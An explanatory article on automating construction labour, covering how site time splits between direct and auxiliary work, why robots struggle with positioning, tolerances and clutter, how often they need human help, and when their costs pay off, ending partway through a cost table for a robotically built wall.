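# The automation of construction labour: which tasks go first and why progress is slow

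## What does construction work consist of, and what counts as automating it?

Construction automation is the use of robots, self-driving machines and software to do work that people would otherwise do in building, altering and repairing houses, roads and other structures. It includes driverless bulldozers, machines that drill ceilings or lay bricks, factories that make finished walls, and programs that plan or check the work. Interest in it comes mostly from complaints that the industry's output per hour has hardly grown and that firms struggle to fill vacancies. People still do most of the work on an ordinary site, using hand tools, power tools and machines they drive themselves.

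The US had 8.33 million construction employees in June 2026, not counting the self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Construction* (2026).

### How a building goes up, and who does it

The stages of a project come in a fairly fixed order, although they overlap. Earthwork comes first. Equipment operators clear, dig and level the ground with excavators and bulldozers, while labourers dig the smaller trenches, backfill them and compact the soil. For the foundations, carpenters build forms (the moulds that hold wet concrete), ironworkers place reinforcing steel inside them, and a concrete crew pours and levels the concrete. Ironworkers build the structure if it is steel, carpenters if it is timber, and masons if it is brick or block. Roofers, glaziers and masons then enclose the building against the weather. Once the inside is dry, electricians, plumbers and sheet metal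 workers install the services (wiring, pipes and air ducts). The finishes come last and consist of insulation, drywall (the plasterboard sheets that line most American rooms), tiles, floors and paint.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes about twenty occupations in construction and extraction, but work on a site is not divided as neatly as their names suggest. For example, according to the Bureau's *Carpenters*, one carpenter may spend a career on concrete forms for bridge pillars and another on kitchen cabinets, and some hang drywall. Labourers work at every stage. Their duties, as listed in the Bureau's *Construction Laborers and Helpers*, include clearing debris, unloading materials, putting up and taking down scaffolding, and assisting the skilled trades. A further 185,000 or so helpers do similar work for one trade each, including 65,000 for electricians and 14,100 for masons and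 tile setters.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drywall Installers, Ceiling Tile Installers, and Tapers* separates the people who hang the boards from the tapers, who cover the joints and smooth them for painting. These are the 2025 counts for the main trades:

| Trade | US jobs, 2025 | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Construction labourers | 1,489,300 | All workers, including the self-employed |
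| Carpenters | 889,700 | All workers, including the self-employed |
| Electricians | 599,700 | Employees of construction firms only |
| Equipment operators | 302,290 | Employees of construction firms only |
| Drywall and ceiling tile installers | 102,200 | All workers, including the self-employed |
| Tapers | 15,800 | All workers, including the self-employed |

The narrower way of counting gives 570,980 carpenters and the broader one gives 889,700, so the table makes the number of electricians look too small compared with the number of carpenters.

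These figures also combine new building with additions, alterations, maintenance and repair, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts in the same sector and does not separate in its job counts. A robot announced for "drywall work" may therefore do only part of that work, which also includes patching a single damaged panel in a tenant's furnished home.

These workers are spread across several firms. The building's owner typically signs a prime contract with a general contractor, who runs the project, divides it by trade, and subcontracts excavation, wiring, drywall and other parts to separate firms. About 61% of drywall installers and 63% of tapers work for drywall and insulation contractors, and another 19% of each are self-employed. The firms are small. The United States had about 957,000 private construction establishments at the end of 2025, with an average of fewer than nine employees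 each.

So the firm that might buy a drywall robot controls little besides the drywall. It does not decide when the electricians leave the room or who gets the crane. At one Canadian site observed for *Setting Target Rates for Construction Activity Analysis Categories* (Shahtaheri, 2012), one subcontractor's labourers were working excessively hard while other subcontractors' crews waited for materials.

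### Where the hours go

To estimate how site workers spend their day, an observer walks the site on random routes and notes what each worker is doing at the moment they are seen. About 510 observations per period are enough to estimate the share of time spent on each activity with an error of 5% at 95% confidence. The fullest version of this method, activity analysis, sorts the observations into seven categories: direct work, preparation, tools and equipment, material handling, waiting, travel and personal time.

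Direct work, such as screwing a board to a wall, adds to the building itself. Auxiliary work supports it, and includes carrying the board in, setting up the lift and finding the right screws. Jang, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Task-Aware Positioning for Improvisational Tasks in Mobile Construction Robots*, report that auxiliary work takes 47.8% of productive time on construction sites and direct work 52.2%. They attribute the split to Gouett, Haas and colleagues (2011), in *Activity Analysis for Direct-Work Rate Improvement in Construction*, who tested activity analysis in six case studies and then examined 26 project data points from two large construction firms. The researchers aimed to show that managers could raise the share of direct work, not to estimate an industry average, and they did not choose the sites to represent all construction.

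The sites were probably not much like a housing estate, either. Shahtaheri, working in the same research group at the University of Waterloo, combined results from eight US projects in earlier activity-analysis research with visits to three Canadian sites, and described the data as industrial construction. The workers included pipefitters and boilermakers as well as electricians and ironworkers. On average they spent 32% of their time on direct work, 27% on supporting work and 41% on waiting, walking and personal time. Direct and supporting work, the "productive time", therefore made up only about three fifths of the time that employers paid for. It divided 54 to 46, close to the split that Jang and colleagues quote.

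For much of the rest, workers are held up rather than idle by choice. *Don't Blame the Workers*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, reports a 2006 survey in which 1,996 craft workers listed what kept them waiting. They cited engineers who had not replied about unclear plans, the search for tools, and the lack of a forklift to move the drywall, which would also stop a robot.

Other measurements give similar averages for direct work, but they vary widely. In *What a Waste of Time*, Wandahl, Neve and Lerche (2021) collected 474 case studies going back to the 1970s and found that direct work took up an average of 43.6% of working time, with a standard deviation of 16.5 percentage points. Goodrum, Zhai and colleagues, in *Productivity Research Program* (2011), give a typical ceiling of 35 to 45%. Wandahl and colleagues attributed the uncertainty mainly to disagreement among researchers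 about what counts as direct work. Fetching a tool from across the room, for example, could be counted as part of the job or as support for it. The 47.8% figure is less exact than it looks, and the evidence supports little more than the claim that roughly half of productive time, and well under half of paid time, goes into the building itself.

Even by this rough breakdown, automating direct work would save only part of a crew's hours. With a machine doing all the direct work on Shahtaheri's average site, the crew would still need 46% of its old hours if waiting and walking shrank in proportion to the work, and 68% if they didn't shrink at all. Both figures assume that nobody has to set up the robot, refill it or move it to the next room.

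Trades differ in how much of their time goes to direct work, which affects how much of each job a machine can take over. At the Canadian site with the crane problem, Shahtaheri recorded equipment operators at direct work in 64% of observations, against 30% for the general civil crew and 31% for pipefitters. The operators handled no materials and hardly ever fetched tools. Excluding waiting, walking and breaks, direct work made up 87% of their time but only 52% of the civil crew's. The operator figures cover four people over three days, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the gap exists because an operator sits in a machine and runs it while someone else brings the fuel and checks the trench. A computer that can run the excavator therefore takes over most of the operator's job, whereas fitting pipe is a much smaller part of a pipefitter's.

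Workers also switch between direct and auxiliary work throughout the day. In *Unlocking Productivity*, Görsch, Seppänen and colleagues (2024) timed mechanical, electrical and plumbing workers and found that their installation work was interrupted very frequently. During the short interruptions, workers adjusted the work area or handled material, then went back to installing. A person does this without thinking, but if a robot does the installing, somebody has to stay nearby to make the adjustments.

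One objection to this arithmetic is that it holds the steps of the job fixed. A researcher interviewed in Michigan Engineering's *Remodeling the construction industry* (2021) calls it inefficient to give a robot steps two to four of an existing five-step job, and would rather ask how people and robots together might redo the steps. That seems right. If boards arrive cut to size, nobody has to measure and cut them on site or sweep up the offcuts. But a subcontractor with a new robot cannot make that change alone, because it also involves the designer, the supplier and the general contractor.

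### From the powered tool to the empty cab

"Automated" covers several arrangements that require different amounts of human attention. With a powered tool, such as a nail gun, the machine supplies the force and the worker does everything else. In teleoperation, a person controls the machine from a distance throughout the work. This can keep the worker away from dust or a dangerous edge, but it still requires one person per machine. In supervised autonomy, the machine does the work while a person on site watches and can take over. In operator-free operation, nobody sits in the cab, and the machine alerts a person when it is stuck.

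The distinction matters because the labour a machine saves depends on how much of its working time requires a person, as well as how fast it works. If a machine needs a person for a share *a* of its working time and works at *r* times the speed of one worker, a task that used to take one hour of labour takes *a*/*r* hours. A teleoperated machine that matches a worker's pace (*a* = 1, *r* = 1) saves no labour. A supervised machine with a full-time minder saves half the labour if it works twice as fast as a worker (*a* = 1, *r* = 2). An operator-free machine that works at half a worker's speed but needs help only a tenth of the time (*a* = 0.1, *r* = 0.5) reduces the hour to 12 minutes. If direct work takes 52.2% of a job's productive hours and auxiliary work takes 47.8%, using the supervised machine for all the direct work and leaving the auxiliary work unchanged cuts total productive hours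 by about 26%.

To work with less help, a machine has to locate both itself and the work. Many projects now have a building information model (BIM), a 3D model of the building with data on each part. A robot can use it to find the position of a wall or a hole. The model does not normally record where the crew left the ladder or stacked the boards, so it is more useful for direct work than for auxiliary work.

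### A drywall crew's day

A drywall crew of four works 32 hours of labour in an eight-hour day, hanging boards in some rooms and finishing joints in others. If the crew's time divides as it did on Shahtaheri's sites, which is only a guess for drywall, about 10 of those hours go to direct work. Measuring, cutting and fastening boards might take five of the 10, taping and coating the joints three, and sanding two. Another 9 hours go to carrying boards, setting up lifts and scaffolds, checking drawings, mixing compound and cleaning up. The remaining 13 go to waiting, walking and breaks.

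A robot that coats and sands takes over perhaps four of the 32 hours, since someone still has to tape the joints first. If a worker spends one hour moving it, filling it and touching up the corners it could not reach, the crew saves three hours, or 9%. That is a useful saving in a tiring part of the job, but the crew still does most of the drywall work.

People make three different claims about a machine like this, often in the same sentence. The first is that it can do the task, which a demonstration can prove. Jang and colleagues, for instance, put their software on a four-legged robot and gave it spoken-style instructions, such as to find the box blocking a door. It went to the right place in 92.2% of tasks, taking about two minutes each. The tests took place in a controlled indoor setting, not on a construction site, and the robot only had to stand within a metre of the box, not move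 it.

A stronger claim is that the machine does the task in paid work. For the drywall robot, this means a contractor uses it on ordinary jobs, with an ordinary crew and a deadline, and keeps using it after the manufacturer's engineers have left. A pilot project falls short of that, but "deployed" can refer to either.

Automating a task does not necessarily mean that fewer people have work. A task is one piece of work, such as sanding a joint, while an occupation is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Saving three hours a day does not remove anyone from a crew of four. The crew may finish the building sooner and start on the next, or the contractor may bid lower and win more jobs, or may hire one fewer apprentice after a year or two. Finding out which of these happened requires comparing the number of workers with the amount of building done.

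Employment can also fall without robots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects slightly fewer tapers in 2035 than in 2025 and attributes the decline to new tools that let workers do more in less time.

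## What makes building work physically hard for robots?

In a factory, the product comes to the robot. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a station on an electric-motor line where a worker loads motor cores into a cell, a robot inserts and solders three power cables, and a worker removes the finished motor. The cores lie at random angles, so the robot must adjust to each one. But the cell stays in place, so engineers need to measure its surroundings only once.

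A building is too big to bring to a robot, so the robot has to move around a site that changes while it works. According to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), some sites gain new rooms or floors within days, which makes last week's map unreliable. After finishing one room, a drywall robot has to work out its position again in the next, get past anything electricians left on the floor, and adjust for walls that are not exactly where the drawing shows them.

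### Finding a position to within millimetres

A plumber hanging a pipe can measure from the nearest wall, but a robot drilling the holes for the hangers needs coordinates. For mechanical, electrical and plumbing work, these must be accurate to within a centimetre, according to Kindle, Loetscher and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Robotic Precision in Construction*. The team, from ETH Zurich and the toolmaker Hilti, worked with a prototype of Hilti's JaiBot, a 700 kg machine on rubber tracks that lifts a drilling arm to the ceiling on an extending column.

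The usual reference is a total station, a surveying instrument that measures the angles and distance to a reflector to locate it within millimetres. It usually cannot follow the drill continuously, because it needs a clear line of sight and has trouble tracking a fast-moving arm. So the robot parks, moves a reflector on its arm to a few points for the instrument to measure, and from then on calculates the drill's position from the angles of its own joints. It has to repeat these measurements whenever it drives to a new spot. A simple calculation from joint angles assumes a rigid machine, but the robot's tracks compress under load, its column bends, temperature changes the stiffness of both, and the column's bearings loosen with wear.

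Kindle and colleagues added two accelerometers, which detect tilt from the direction of gravity, and tested the robot on a pallet, on pieces of wood, on a small seesaw and outdoors at 9°C. With the accelerometers, 95% of sideways errors were within 3.5 mm, compared with 7.0 mm for a standard model of the bending. The height error hardly changed, falling from 3.0 mm to 2.8 mm.

Researchers would like to replace the total station by matching a robot's camera images or laser scans to the building information model or the drawings. Camera-based positioning drifts on real sites, and *BIM-Informed Visual SLAM for Construction Environments* (2025) reduced the error in the estimated path by about 25% by using the model's walls as a reference. Drawings can also differ from what the robot maps. *CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical mismatch of 28 to 39 cm on three floors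 of an active site, compared with 13.5 cm in an office. An error of 28 to 39 cm may be small enough to send a robot to the right room, but it is roughly 30 to 40 times too large for drilling holes that must be accurate to within a centimetre. Kindle and colleagues call reliable millimetre positioning directly against the building an open challenge.

### When the building does not match the model

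A robot that followed the drawings perfectly would still miss its target, because no building matches its drawings exactly. Specifications allow for this inexactness with tolerances, which are permitted deviations from a specified size or position. Under the American Concrete Institute's standard, the underside of a typical floor slab can be 3/4 inch (19 mm) above or below its design height, according to *Understanding ACI 117 Construction Tolerances and Tools* (Ahern, 2023).

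Suppose a robot has to drill a hole 50 mm deep into that underside, and stops the drill at the height where the hole should end according to the model. If the slab is at one of its limits, the hole will be 31 mm or 69 mm deep. The JaiBot's height error of 2.8 mm widens the range to between 28 and 72 mm. A robot with no height error would remove only about 3 mm from each end of that range.

The largest errors rarely occur together. Independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 19.2 mm here instead of 21.8 mm. Under the standard, builders also can't just add up the permitted deviations. The top and underside of a slab may each be 19 mm too high or too low, but the slab may not be more than 1/4 inch (6 mm) too thin. The height limits apply before the crew removes the props, and the slab may sag afterwards.

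A robot can control the depth of a hole by measuring from the surface itself. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot located the surface of a mock façade with a depth camera before drilling, and its successful holes averaged 52.1 mm deep against a target of 50 mm. Sideways position is harder because it depends on what the hole is for, so somebody has to choose it or write a rule for it. If a wall stands 19 mm off plan, the bracket for a cupboard should probably move with the wall, while the hanger for a pipe that runs through five rooms should stay in line with the other hangers.

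Trades also work to different tolerances. The concrete standard allows the shaft of a tall lift to be off by up to 6 inches (152 mm), but the lift industry's standard allows only 2 inches (51 mm), according to ForConstructionPros' *Having tolerance compatibility problems*. A concrete crew can therefore meet its standard and still build a shaft that doesn't meet the lift industry's.

A robot sometimes cannot tell from its scans whether a building differs from its plans. Suppose it scans a single room and the walls appear 20 cm from where the building information model (BIM) puts them. Either the builders put the room in the wrong place or the robot has misjudged its own position, and the scan looks the same in both cases. More scanning inside the room doesn't help. *When to Trust the BIM* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies which layouts allow the two causes to be distinguished, and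 presents software that waits until the robot has scanned something else, such as a wall outside the door. In 7,200 simulated cases where the cause was ambiguous, the software gave only 120 answers, one of them wrong. A comparison method that answered equally often was wrong 38 times. Until the software gives an answer, the robot has to rely on its own estimate of its movements, which may be the source of the 20 cm discrepancy.

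### Moving, lifting and reaching

According to *Learning Transferability* (2026), rough ground, debris and stairs have led researchers to turn from wheeled robots to four-legged ones, although stairs inside buildings remain difficult. In *Towards Autonomous Bricklaying Using Boston Dynamics Spot* (Sorensen, vom Hofe and Fitzek, 2026), the four-legged robot Spot managed outdoor steps while fetching wooden blocks from one level and stacking them on another. A person had recorded its route beforehand, so the test provides little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar staircases.

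A machine light enough to do this is weaker and less accurate than a heavier one. Spot's arm lifts 11 kg and reaches just under a metre. Sorensen and colleagues cite the In situ Fabricator, a tracked research robot that weighs 1.4 tonnes, carries 40 kg and reaches 2.55 m. It placed 1,600 bricks with a maximum error of 7 mm. Spot's average error in indoor tests was below 10 mm, but occasional large misses raised its root-mean-square error, which gives them extra weight, to 27.7 mm. Spot also spent 63% of its time walking, even though the blocks were only 4 m from the wall.

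Weight helps a robot hold a tool steady, but a heavy robot needs a floor strong enough to support it and a lift or hoist to move between storeys. Clutter also limits where robots can work. Robots such as the JaiBot work mostly in unobstructed spaces and at preset heights, according to *Holistic Construction Automation with Modular Robots* (2024). The paper proposes arms made of interchangeable modules that a crew can carry in and reassemble to suit the job.

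### Materials, weather and poor connections

Robots do best with parts that keep their shape. A cable or a sheet of soft insulation bends as the gripper moves it. Mortar is also difficult, and the founder of a bricklaying-robot company admits in Sifted's *Construction robots* to having underestimated it. Even hard materials vary, and a drill can jam in them. Chen and colleagues programmed their drill to withdraw if its motor drew more than 5 amps for over two seconds, a sign that the bit had jammed. Withdrawing protects the drill but leaves the hole unfinished.

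Rain, dust and dirt affect both the machine and its sensors. The founder interviewed by Sifted says a bump on the drive to the site can also knock a robot out of calibration. Chen and colleagues' robot succeeded at 96% of holes in normal light, but 75% in dim light and 63% under changing coloured lights.

A robot that depends on a remote computer or operator needs a good connection, which an unfinished building may not have. In the block-stacking tests, Spot's six cameras produced colour and depth images at 3.5 frames a second. If all six ran at that rate, they would have sent roughly 260 megabits a second. Engineers can compress the images or do the urgent processing on the robot. In tests with a four-legged robot, Jang and colleagues used the robot's onboard computer for everything that needed a response within a tenth of a second and sent the slower reasoning to a remote AI model. Waiting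 for that model was the main reason each task took about two minutes.

### Working near people

The simplest safety rule is to stop when anyone comes close. In *Large language model and reinforcement learning based autonomous construction and progress updates* (2026), a computer-controlled crane placing blocks for a retaining wall continued only once nobody was in the work area. On a crowded floor, this rule could keep a robot idle for much of the day.

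Ali Pour and colleagues instead used the site's work schedule. Their software marks the rooms where hazardous work is scheduled and plans a route around them. They tested it at 89 points in four weekly schedules, using data that a robot had recorded on the site and in an office. It found a permitted route in 74 cases, and none of these routes crossed a forbidden zone. In the other 15, the start or the destination lay inside a forbidden zone, so the software planned no route. A language model also checks the notes on zones that the schedule marks only as "caution", in case they describe a greater danger, such as an unguarded edge. It classified all eight test cases correctly, but the notes in those cases were accurate, and busy site staff may not always write accurate notes.

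The drawings also raised the system's success rate on 54 navigation requests from 13.0% to 72.2%. A method that identifies rooms by their appearance got only one of 30 right, and none on the construction site, where an unfinished kitchen looks much like an unfinished office. Most of this evidence comes from planning on recorded data, although 12 live runs, some with a humanoid robot, also went as planned.

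Sound can warn of hazards that a camera misses. In *Control Barrier Functions with Audio Risk Awareness for Robot Safe Navigation*, Mootz and Akhavian (2026) simulated a robot that widens its safety margin around obstacles when its microphone picks up a jackhammer. A control rule corrects the robot's speed and steering only when its planned movement would take it inside the margin. The robot never entered the margin, but it often got stuck. Across tests with and without the jackhammer, it reached its target in 40.2% of runs with circular margins and 76.5% of runs with oval margins that pointed towards the target.

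### How often a person has to step in

A stuck robot may be safe, but somebody has to free it. If a machine performs *n* operations an hour and succeeds at a share *p* of them, it needs *n*(1 − *p*) interventions an hour. At 200 operations an hour, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% reduces interventions from two an hour to one every five hours. If each intervention takes *t* minutes, the machine needs a person for a share *n*(1 − *p*)*t*/60 of its working time. This share is the *a* in the earlier calculation of labour saved.

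The table assumes 200 operations an hour and five minutes per intervention, including the walk. The last three success rates come from Chen and colleagues' drilling tests.

| Conditions | Success rate | Interventions per hour | Minutes of help per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 99.9% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Hypothetical | 99% | 2 | 10 |
| Calibrated laboratory | 96% | 8 | 40 |
| Dim light | 75% | 50 | 250 |
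| Other objects moving nearby | 42% | 116 | 580 |

If each machine needs ten minutes of help per hour, one person has enough time to look after six, but a machine will have to wait when two stop at once. If stops come at random and repairs vary around an average of five minutes, the standard queueing formula for one repairer gives an average of 4.4 of the six machines running with 99% success, and 5.9 with 99.9%. With 96% success, a person looking after just two machines would keep only about one of them running. An improvement of three or four percentage points, which would seem minor in a research paper, can therefore let one person look after six robots instead of one.

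The low success rates in the table probably exaggerate how much human help the robots need, because failures often share a cause. If a room is too dark, one person with a lamp can prevent the next fifty failures. The 96% figure, however, overstates success, because Chen and colleagues counted any hole the drill made without jamming or running out of time, regardless of its position. The successful holes were an average of 15 mm off target, so few of them would meet the centimetre accuracy that pipes and ducts need.

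When novice operators chose the target for each hole and guided the drill towards it, leaving the fine alignment and drilling to the robot, success stayed between 73% and 82% in all the conditions tested. But each successful hole took about 39 seconds, compared with 15 for the robot alone in good conditions, and kept the operator busy throughout. More practice would presumably help, since the operators had only a short training session.

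A slow machine can have a higher failure rate than a fast one without needing more interventions an hour. The crane that placed retaining-wall blocks failed in about six of 35 experiments, a success rate of 83%. At six lifts an hour, it would need roughly one intervention an hour, fewer than a fast drill with a 99% success rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each failure, since a dropped block is worse than a missing hole.

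The calculation also assumes that the robot can detect when it needs help. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) describes one method, KnowNo, for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo uses a statistical procedure to narrow the possible next actions to those that are plausible enough. The robot acts if only one remains and asks a person if several do. A stricter setting should prevent more mistakes, but it also makes the robot ask more questions, each of which counts as an intervention.

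### Work that no plan specifies

Some site work is improvised, meaning that nobody has fixed the task, place or time in advance. For example, when a delivery blocks a corridor, the foreman sends someone to move it. *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration* (Atibila, Kamat and Menassa, 2026) cites earlier research in which every disruption on site required some adaptation, often with a foreman devising the new plan and the crew carrying it out. Jang and colleagues argue that auxiliary work is improvised even more often than direct work. If so, carrying, preparing and setting up, which take roughly half of productive time, will be harder to automate than direct work.

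Atibila and colleagues sorted 214 articles from 2010 to 2025 on a scale that starts with manual work and human-controlled machines. The next levels cover robots that adjust their own movements, learn from demonstrations, or propose plans from a building model for a person to approve. At the top, people and robots solve unexpected problems together. Most of the research is at the lower levels.

Jang and colleagues tested the first step of an improvised task, getting to the right place. The robot uses a drawing to reach the right part of the building. It then sends camera images to a language model, which estimates whether the target is left, right or straight ahead, and whether it is too far away. The robot moves 25 cm or turns 15 degrees, then repeats the process with new images.

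In one set of tests, the researchers put a decoy next to each target, so the robot had to find, for example, the fire extinguisher without a yellow tag. It succeeded in 31 of 35 tasks. In a separate comparison of target selection alone, the system chose correctly 13 times out of 15, while two widely used object-detection programs chose correctly four and five times. The robot also incorporated every change of instruction it received on the way. Seven of the eight failures across all the tests happened in the final approach, when the robot, for example, stopped too far away or went to the wrong object. The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current one might make fewer of these visual errors.

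The robot's overall success rate was 92.2% for single tasks but 82.2% for sessions of one to three tasks, because one failed task made the whole session a failure. At two minutes per task, the robot failed a little over twice an hour, about as often as the fast drill with a 99% success rate.

*Learning to Build* (2026) describes a robot that builds without a preset plan. The robot is given targets that the structure must reach and obstacles it must avoid, and a program trained by trial and error chooses where each piece goes. The method worked on two-dimensional structures in simulation and with a real robot. Somebody still has to set the targets, though, and on a building site, deciding what needs doing is often the part that takes experience.

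### Features that make a task easier to automate

A task suits a robot better the more of these features it has:

- The same operation repeats many times in one area, so the robot seldom has to move and find its position again.
- The machine can reach the work over open, firm ground, without stairs.
- The permitted error is large compared with the machine's own, or the machine can measure from the surface it is working on.
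- The material is stiff and uniform, or its exact final shape matters little.
- Other workers can stay out of the area.
- The machine can detect its own failures, and a person can put them right quickly and cheaply.
- Somebody has specified the work in advance.

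## When does a construction robot pay for itself?

A task can have every feature on that list and still be cheaper to do by hand. Contractors care about the cost of a drilled hole or a sanded wall with and without the robot. The difference depends on the robot's speed, how many hours a year it works, how many people attend it and how big each job is.

### The cost of one unit of work

A machine costs money whether or not it is in use. If its price is *K*, the owner has a yearly capital charge of *aK*, where *a* covers interest and the machine's loss of value. For example, paying off a purchase over four years at 8% interest takes about 30% of the price each year, so *a* = 0.30. Maintenance adds *M* a year. The machine is available for *H* hours a year and does paid work for a share *u* of them, called its utilisation. Each paid hour must therefore cover (*aK* + *M*)/(*Hu*) of these costs.

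Next come the *n* workers who attend the machine, at an hourly cost of *w* each. (Some letters change their meaning here: *n* now plays the part that *a* played in the earlier calculation of labour saved.) Dividing the hourly total by the output per hour, *q*, gives the running cost of one hole or one square metre. Finally, moving the machine to a job and setting it up costs *S*, which the contractor spreads over the *Q* units in that job:

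Cost per unit = [(*aK* + *M*)/(*Hu*) + *nw*]/*q* + *S*/*Q*

The same unit done by hand costs *w* divided by one worker's hourly output. Material costs don't affect the comparison as long as both methods use the same materials.

A hypothetical robot costs $300,000, requires $30,000 of maintenance a year and does the work of four people with one attendant. With *a* = 0.30, its total annual cost is $120,000. At $50 an hour per worker, the hand crew costs $200 an hour and the attendant $50, which leaves $150 an hour to pay for the machine. The robot therefore has to work 800 hours a year to break even, or 40% of an available 2,000, before any setup costs. At 75% utilisation, the machine costs $80 an hour and the contractor saves $70 an hour. A job with a $2,000 setup cost must then last about 29 robot hours to break even, and the contractor would lose $1,300 on a ten-hour job.

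Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Case | Break-even utilisation | Saving per hour at 75% utilisation | Robot hours needed to recover a $2,000 setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 40% | $70 | 29 |
| Second attendant | 60% | $20 | 100 |
| Wage of $30 an hour | 67% | $10 | 200 |
| Both | 100% | −$20 | Never |

Adding a second attendant reduces the saving by the same amount as replacing three people instead of four. Low wages lengthen the payback time because they reduce the saving while the price of the machine stays the same. If one person looked after six machines, the saving would rise from $70 to about $112 an hour, ignoring the time machines spend waiting for help.

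Small jobs make a robot less profitable by raising *S*/*Q* and by lowering utilisation, because nobody pays for the hours it spends in transit or being calibrated. If every eight-hour job needs four hours of moving and setup, utilisation cannot exceed 67% even with a full order book.

### How much of a house can one robot make cheaper?

A robot can be profitable for its owner and still do little to reduce the cost of a building. If a task accounts for a share *s* of the project's cost, and a robot cuts the cost of that task by a fraction *r*, the project's total cost falls by a fraction *s* × *r*. The saving can't exceed *s*, even if the task ends up costing nothing.

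*Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025), from the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), gives an average sale price of $665,298 for a new American house, of which construction accounts for $428,215. The rest goes to the land, the builder's profit, sales commissions and so on. The last column of the table shows what a 25% cut in the cost of each part would save the buyer if the builder passed on the whole saving.

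| Part of the work | Average cost | Share of construction cost | Saving from a 25% cut, as share of sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing, including roof structure | $70,982 | 16.6% | 2.7% |
| Excavation, foundations and concrete | $43,002 | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Electrical, except fixtures | $27,383 | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Plumbing, except fixtures | $27,180 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| Exterior wall finish | $24,450 | 5.7% | 0.9% |
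| Drywall | $13,962 | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Painting | $11,150 | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Cutting all seven costs by a quarter would lower the price by about 8%, but that would require robots in seven trades. A cut that large would also be hard to achieve, because the costs include materials as well as labour. The coating and sanding robot in the earlier drywall example saved three of a crew's 32 hours. Even if the whole drywall bill were wages and the robot cost nothing, that would save about $1,300 a house, or 0.2% of the price.

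The calculation is quite different for a drywall subcontractor, because drywall is nearly all of its costs. A firm that cuts its costs by 5% can win work from its competitors, even though the buyer of the house would never notice the difference.

The dollar figures are rough, because Lynch had usable answers from 41 of the 4,000 builders who received the questionnaire, and their houses were more expensive than the national average. The figures are also ageing. According to NAHB's *Building Material Prices 10% Higher than a Year Ago* (2026), the price index for goods used in new houses, including energy, rose 9.8% in the year to October 2026. If wages rose more slowly, labour is now a smaller share of the cost. According to its *Reminder* (2026), NAHB was still asking builders for newer figures in September 2026. But the shares would have to change enormously before a painting robot could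 make houses cheap.

Construction costs seem to have shifted away from the tasks that suit robots. Drywall fell from 5.5% of construction cost in NAHB's 1998 survey to 3.3% in 2024, while wiring, plumbing, heating and the other main services rose from 13.4% in 2013 to 19.2% in 2024. Different builders answer each survey, so some of this change may be noise.

### When speed is worth more than wages

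The ceiling of *s* × *r* holds only if nothing changes except the task's own cost. But some tasks must be finished before later work can start. A concrete crew, for instance, cannot pour a bridge deck until ironworkers have tied the reinforcing bars. Planners use the term "critical path" for the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. If a robot shortens that chain by *D* days, and each day is worth *V* to whoever is paying, the time saved is worth *VD* on top of any saving in wages.

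Finishing early can be worth far more than the wages saved. Suppose a developer has borrowed $100 million at 7% for a hospital that is almost finished. The interest is about $135,000 a week, not counting lost income from patients. The robot in the worked case saves $105,000 a year at 75% utilisation. A contractor who could use it to open the hospital a week earlier should hire it even if it cost more than the crew.

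Faster completion is a weak argument for using a robot on a single house. Financing costs averaged $10,220 in Lynch's survey, so finishing 10% sooner would save roughly $1,000 if those costs fell in proportion to time. NAHB's *Home Building Regulatory Cost Burdens Increased 40% from 2021 to 2026* (2026) puts the pure cost of regulatory delay during construction at under $2,000 per house.

A robot's speed brings no extra benefit on tasks that are off the critical path. If it drills the ceiling in two days instead of six, but the pipefitters are not due for a fortnight, the project finishes no sooner. Even on the critical path, extra speed stops helping once another task becomes the bottleneck, such as an inspection that happens only on Thursdays.

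A shortage of workers also changes the comparison, because the formula for hand work assumes that the contractor can hire the crew at *w* an hour. In a 2026 survey by the Associated General Contractors and the training body NCCER, cited in Construction Executive's *Robotics Boost Construction Efficiency*, 42% of respondents reported delays because they or their subcontractors were short of workers. Without a robot, those firms may finish late. Shelby Erectors, a Florida firm that uses a robot to tie reinforcing bars, says it saved money and time, which helped it win contracts, according to ForConstructionPros' *Florida Bridge Contractor Automates Rebar Tying to Shave Labor* (2022). However, this is a satisfied customer's account, and it doesn't put a value on the time saved.

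### The cost of a robotically built wall

Few published studies give enough detail to check the formula, and Caputo, Ammar and Johnson (2024) complain in *Assessment of Traditional and Robotic Approaches to Interior Construction Layout* that the industry has no standard criteria for judging how robots affect productivity and cost. The most useful exception is *Productivity of Digital Fabrication in Construction* (de Soto, Agustí-Juan and colleagues, 2018), which costed a concrete wall in an experimental Swiss building. The In situ Fabricator, the tracked research robot mentioned earlier, bent, cut and welded steel wire into a mesh that served as both reinforcement and mould. Workers filled the mesh with concrete and finished the surface by hand.

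The researchers timed the robot on a double-curved wall and adjusted those times to estimate a straight one. Each wall contains 4.39 cubic metres of concrete. They relied on contractors' estimates and standard cost data for hand work, and used American wages throughout. One of the team, Agustí Juan, reprints the full accounts in her 2018 thesis, *Sustainability Assessment and Development of Guidelines for Digital Fabrication in Construction*.

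| Wall | Cost per cubic metre by hand | Cost per cubic metre with robot | Hours by hand | Hours with robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | $1,639 | $5,023 | 24 | 69 |
| Double-curved | $12,262 | $5,288 | 66 | 75 |

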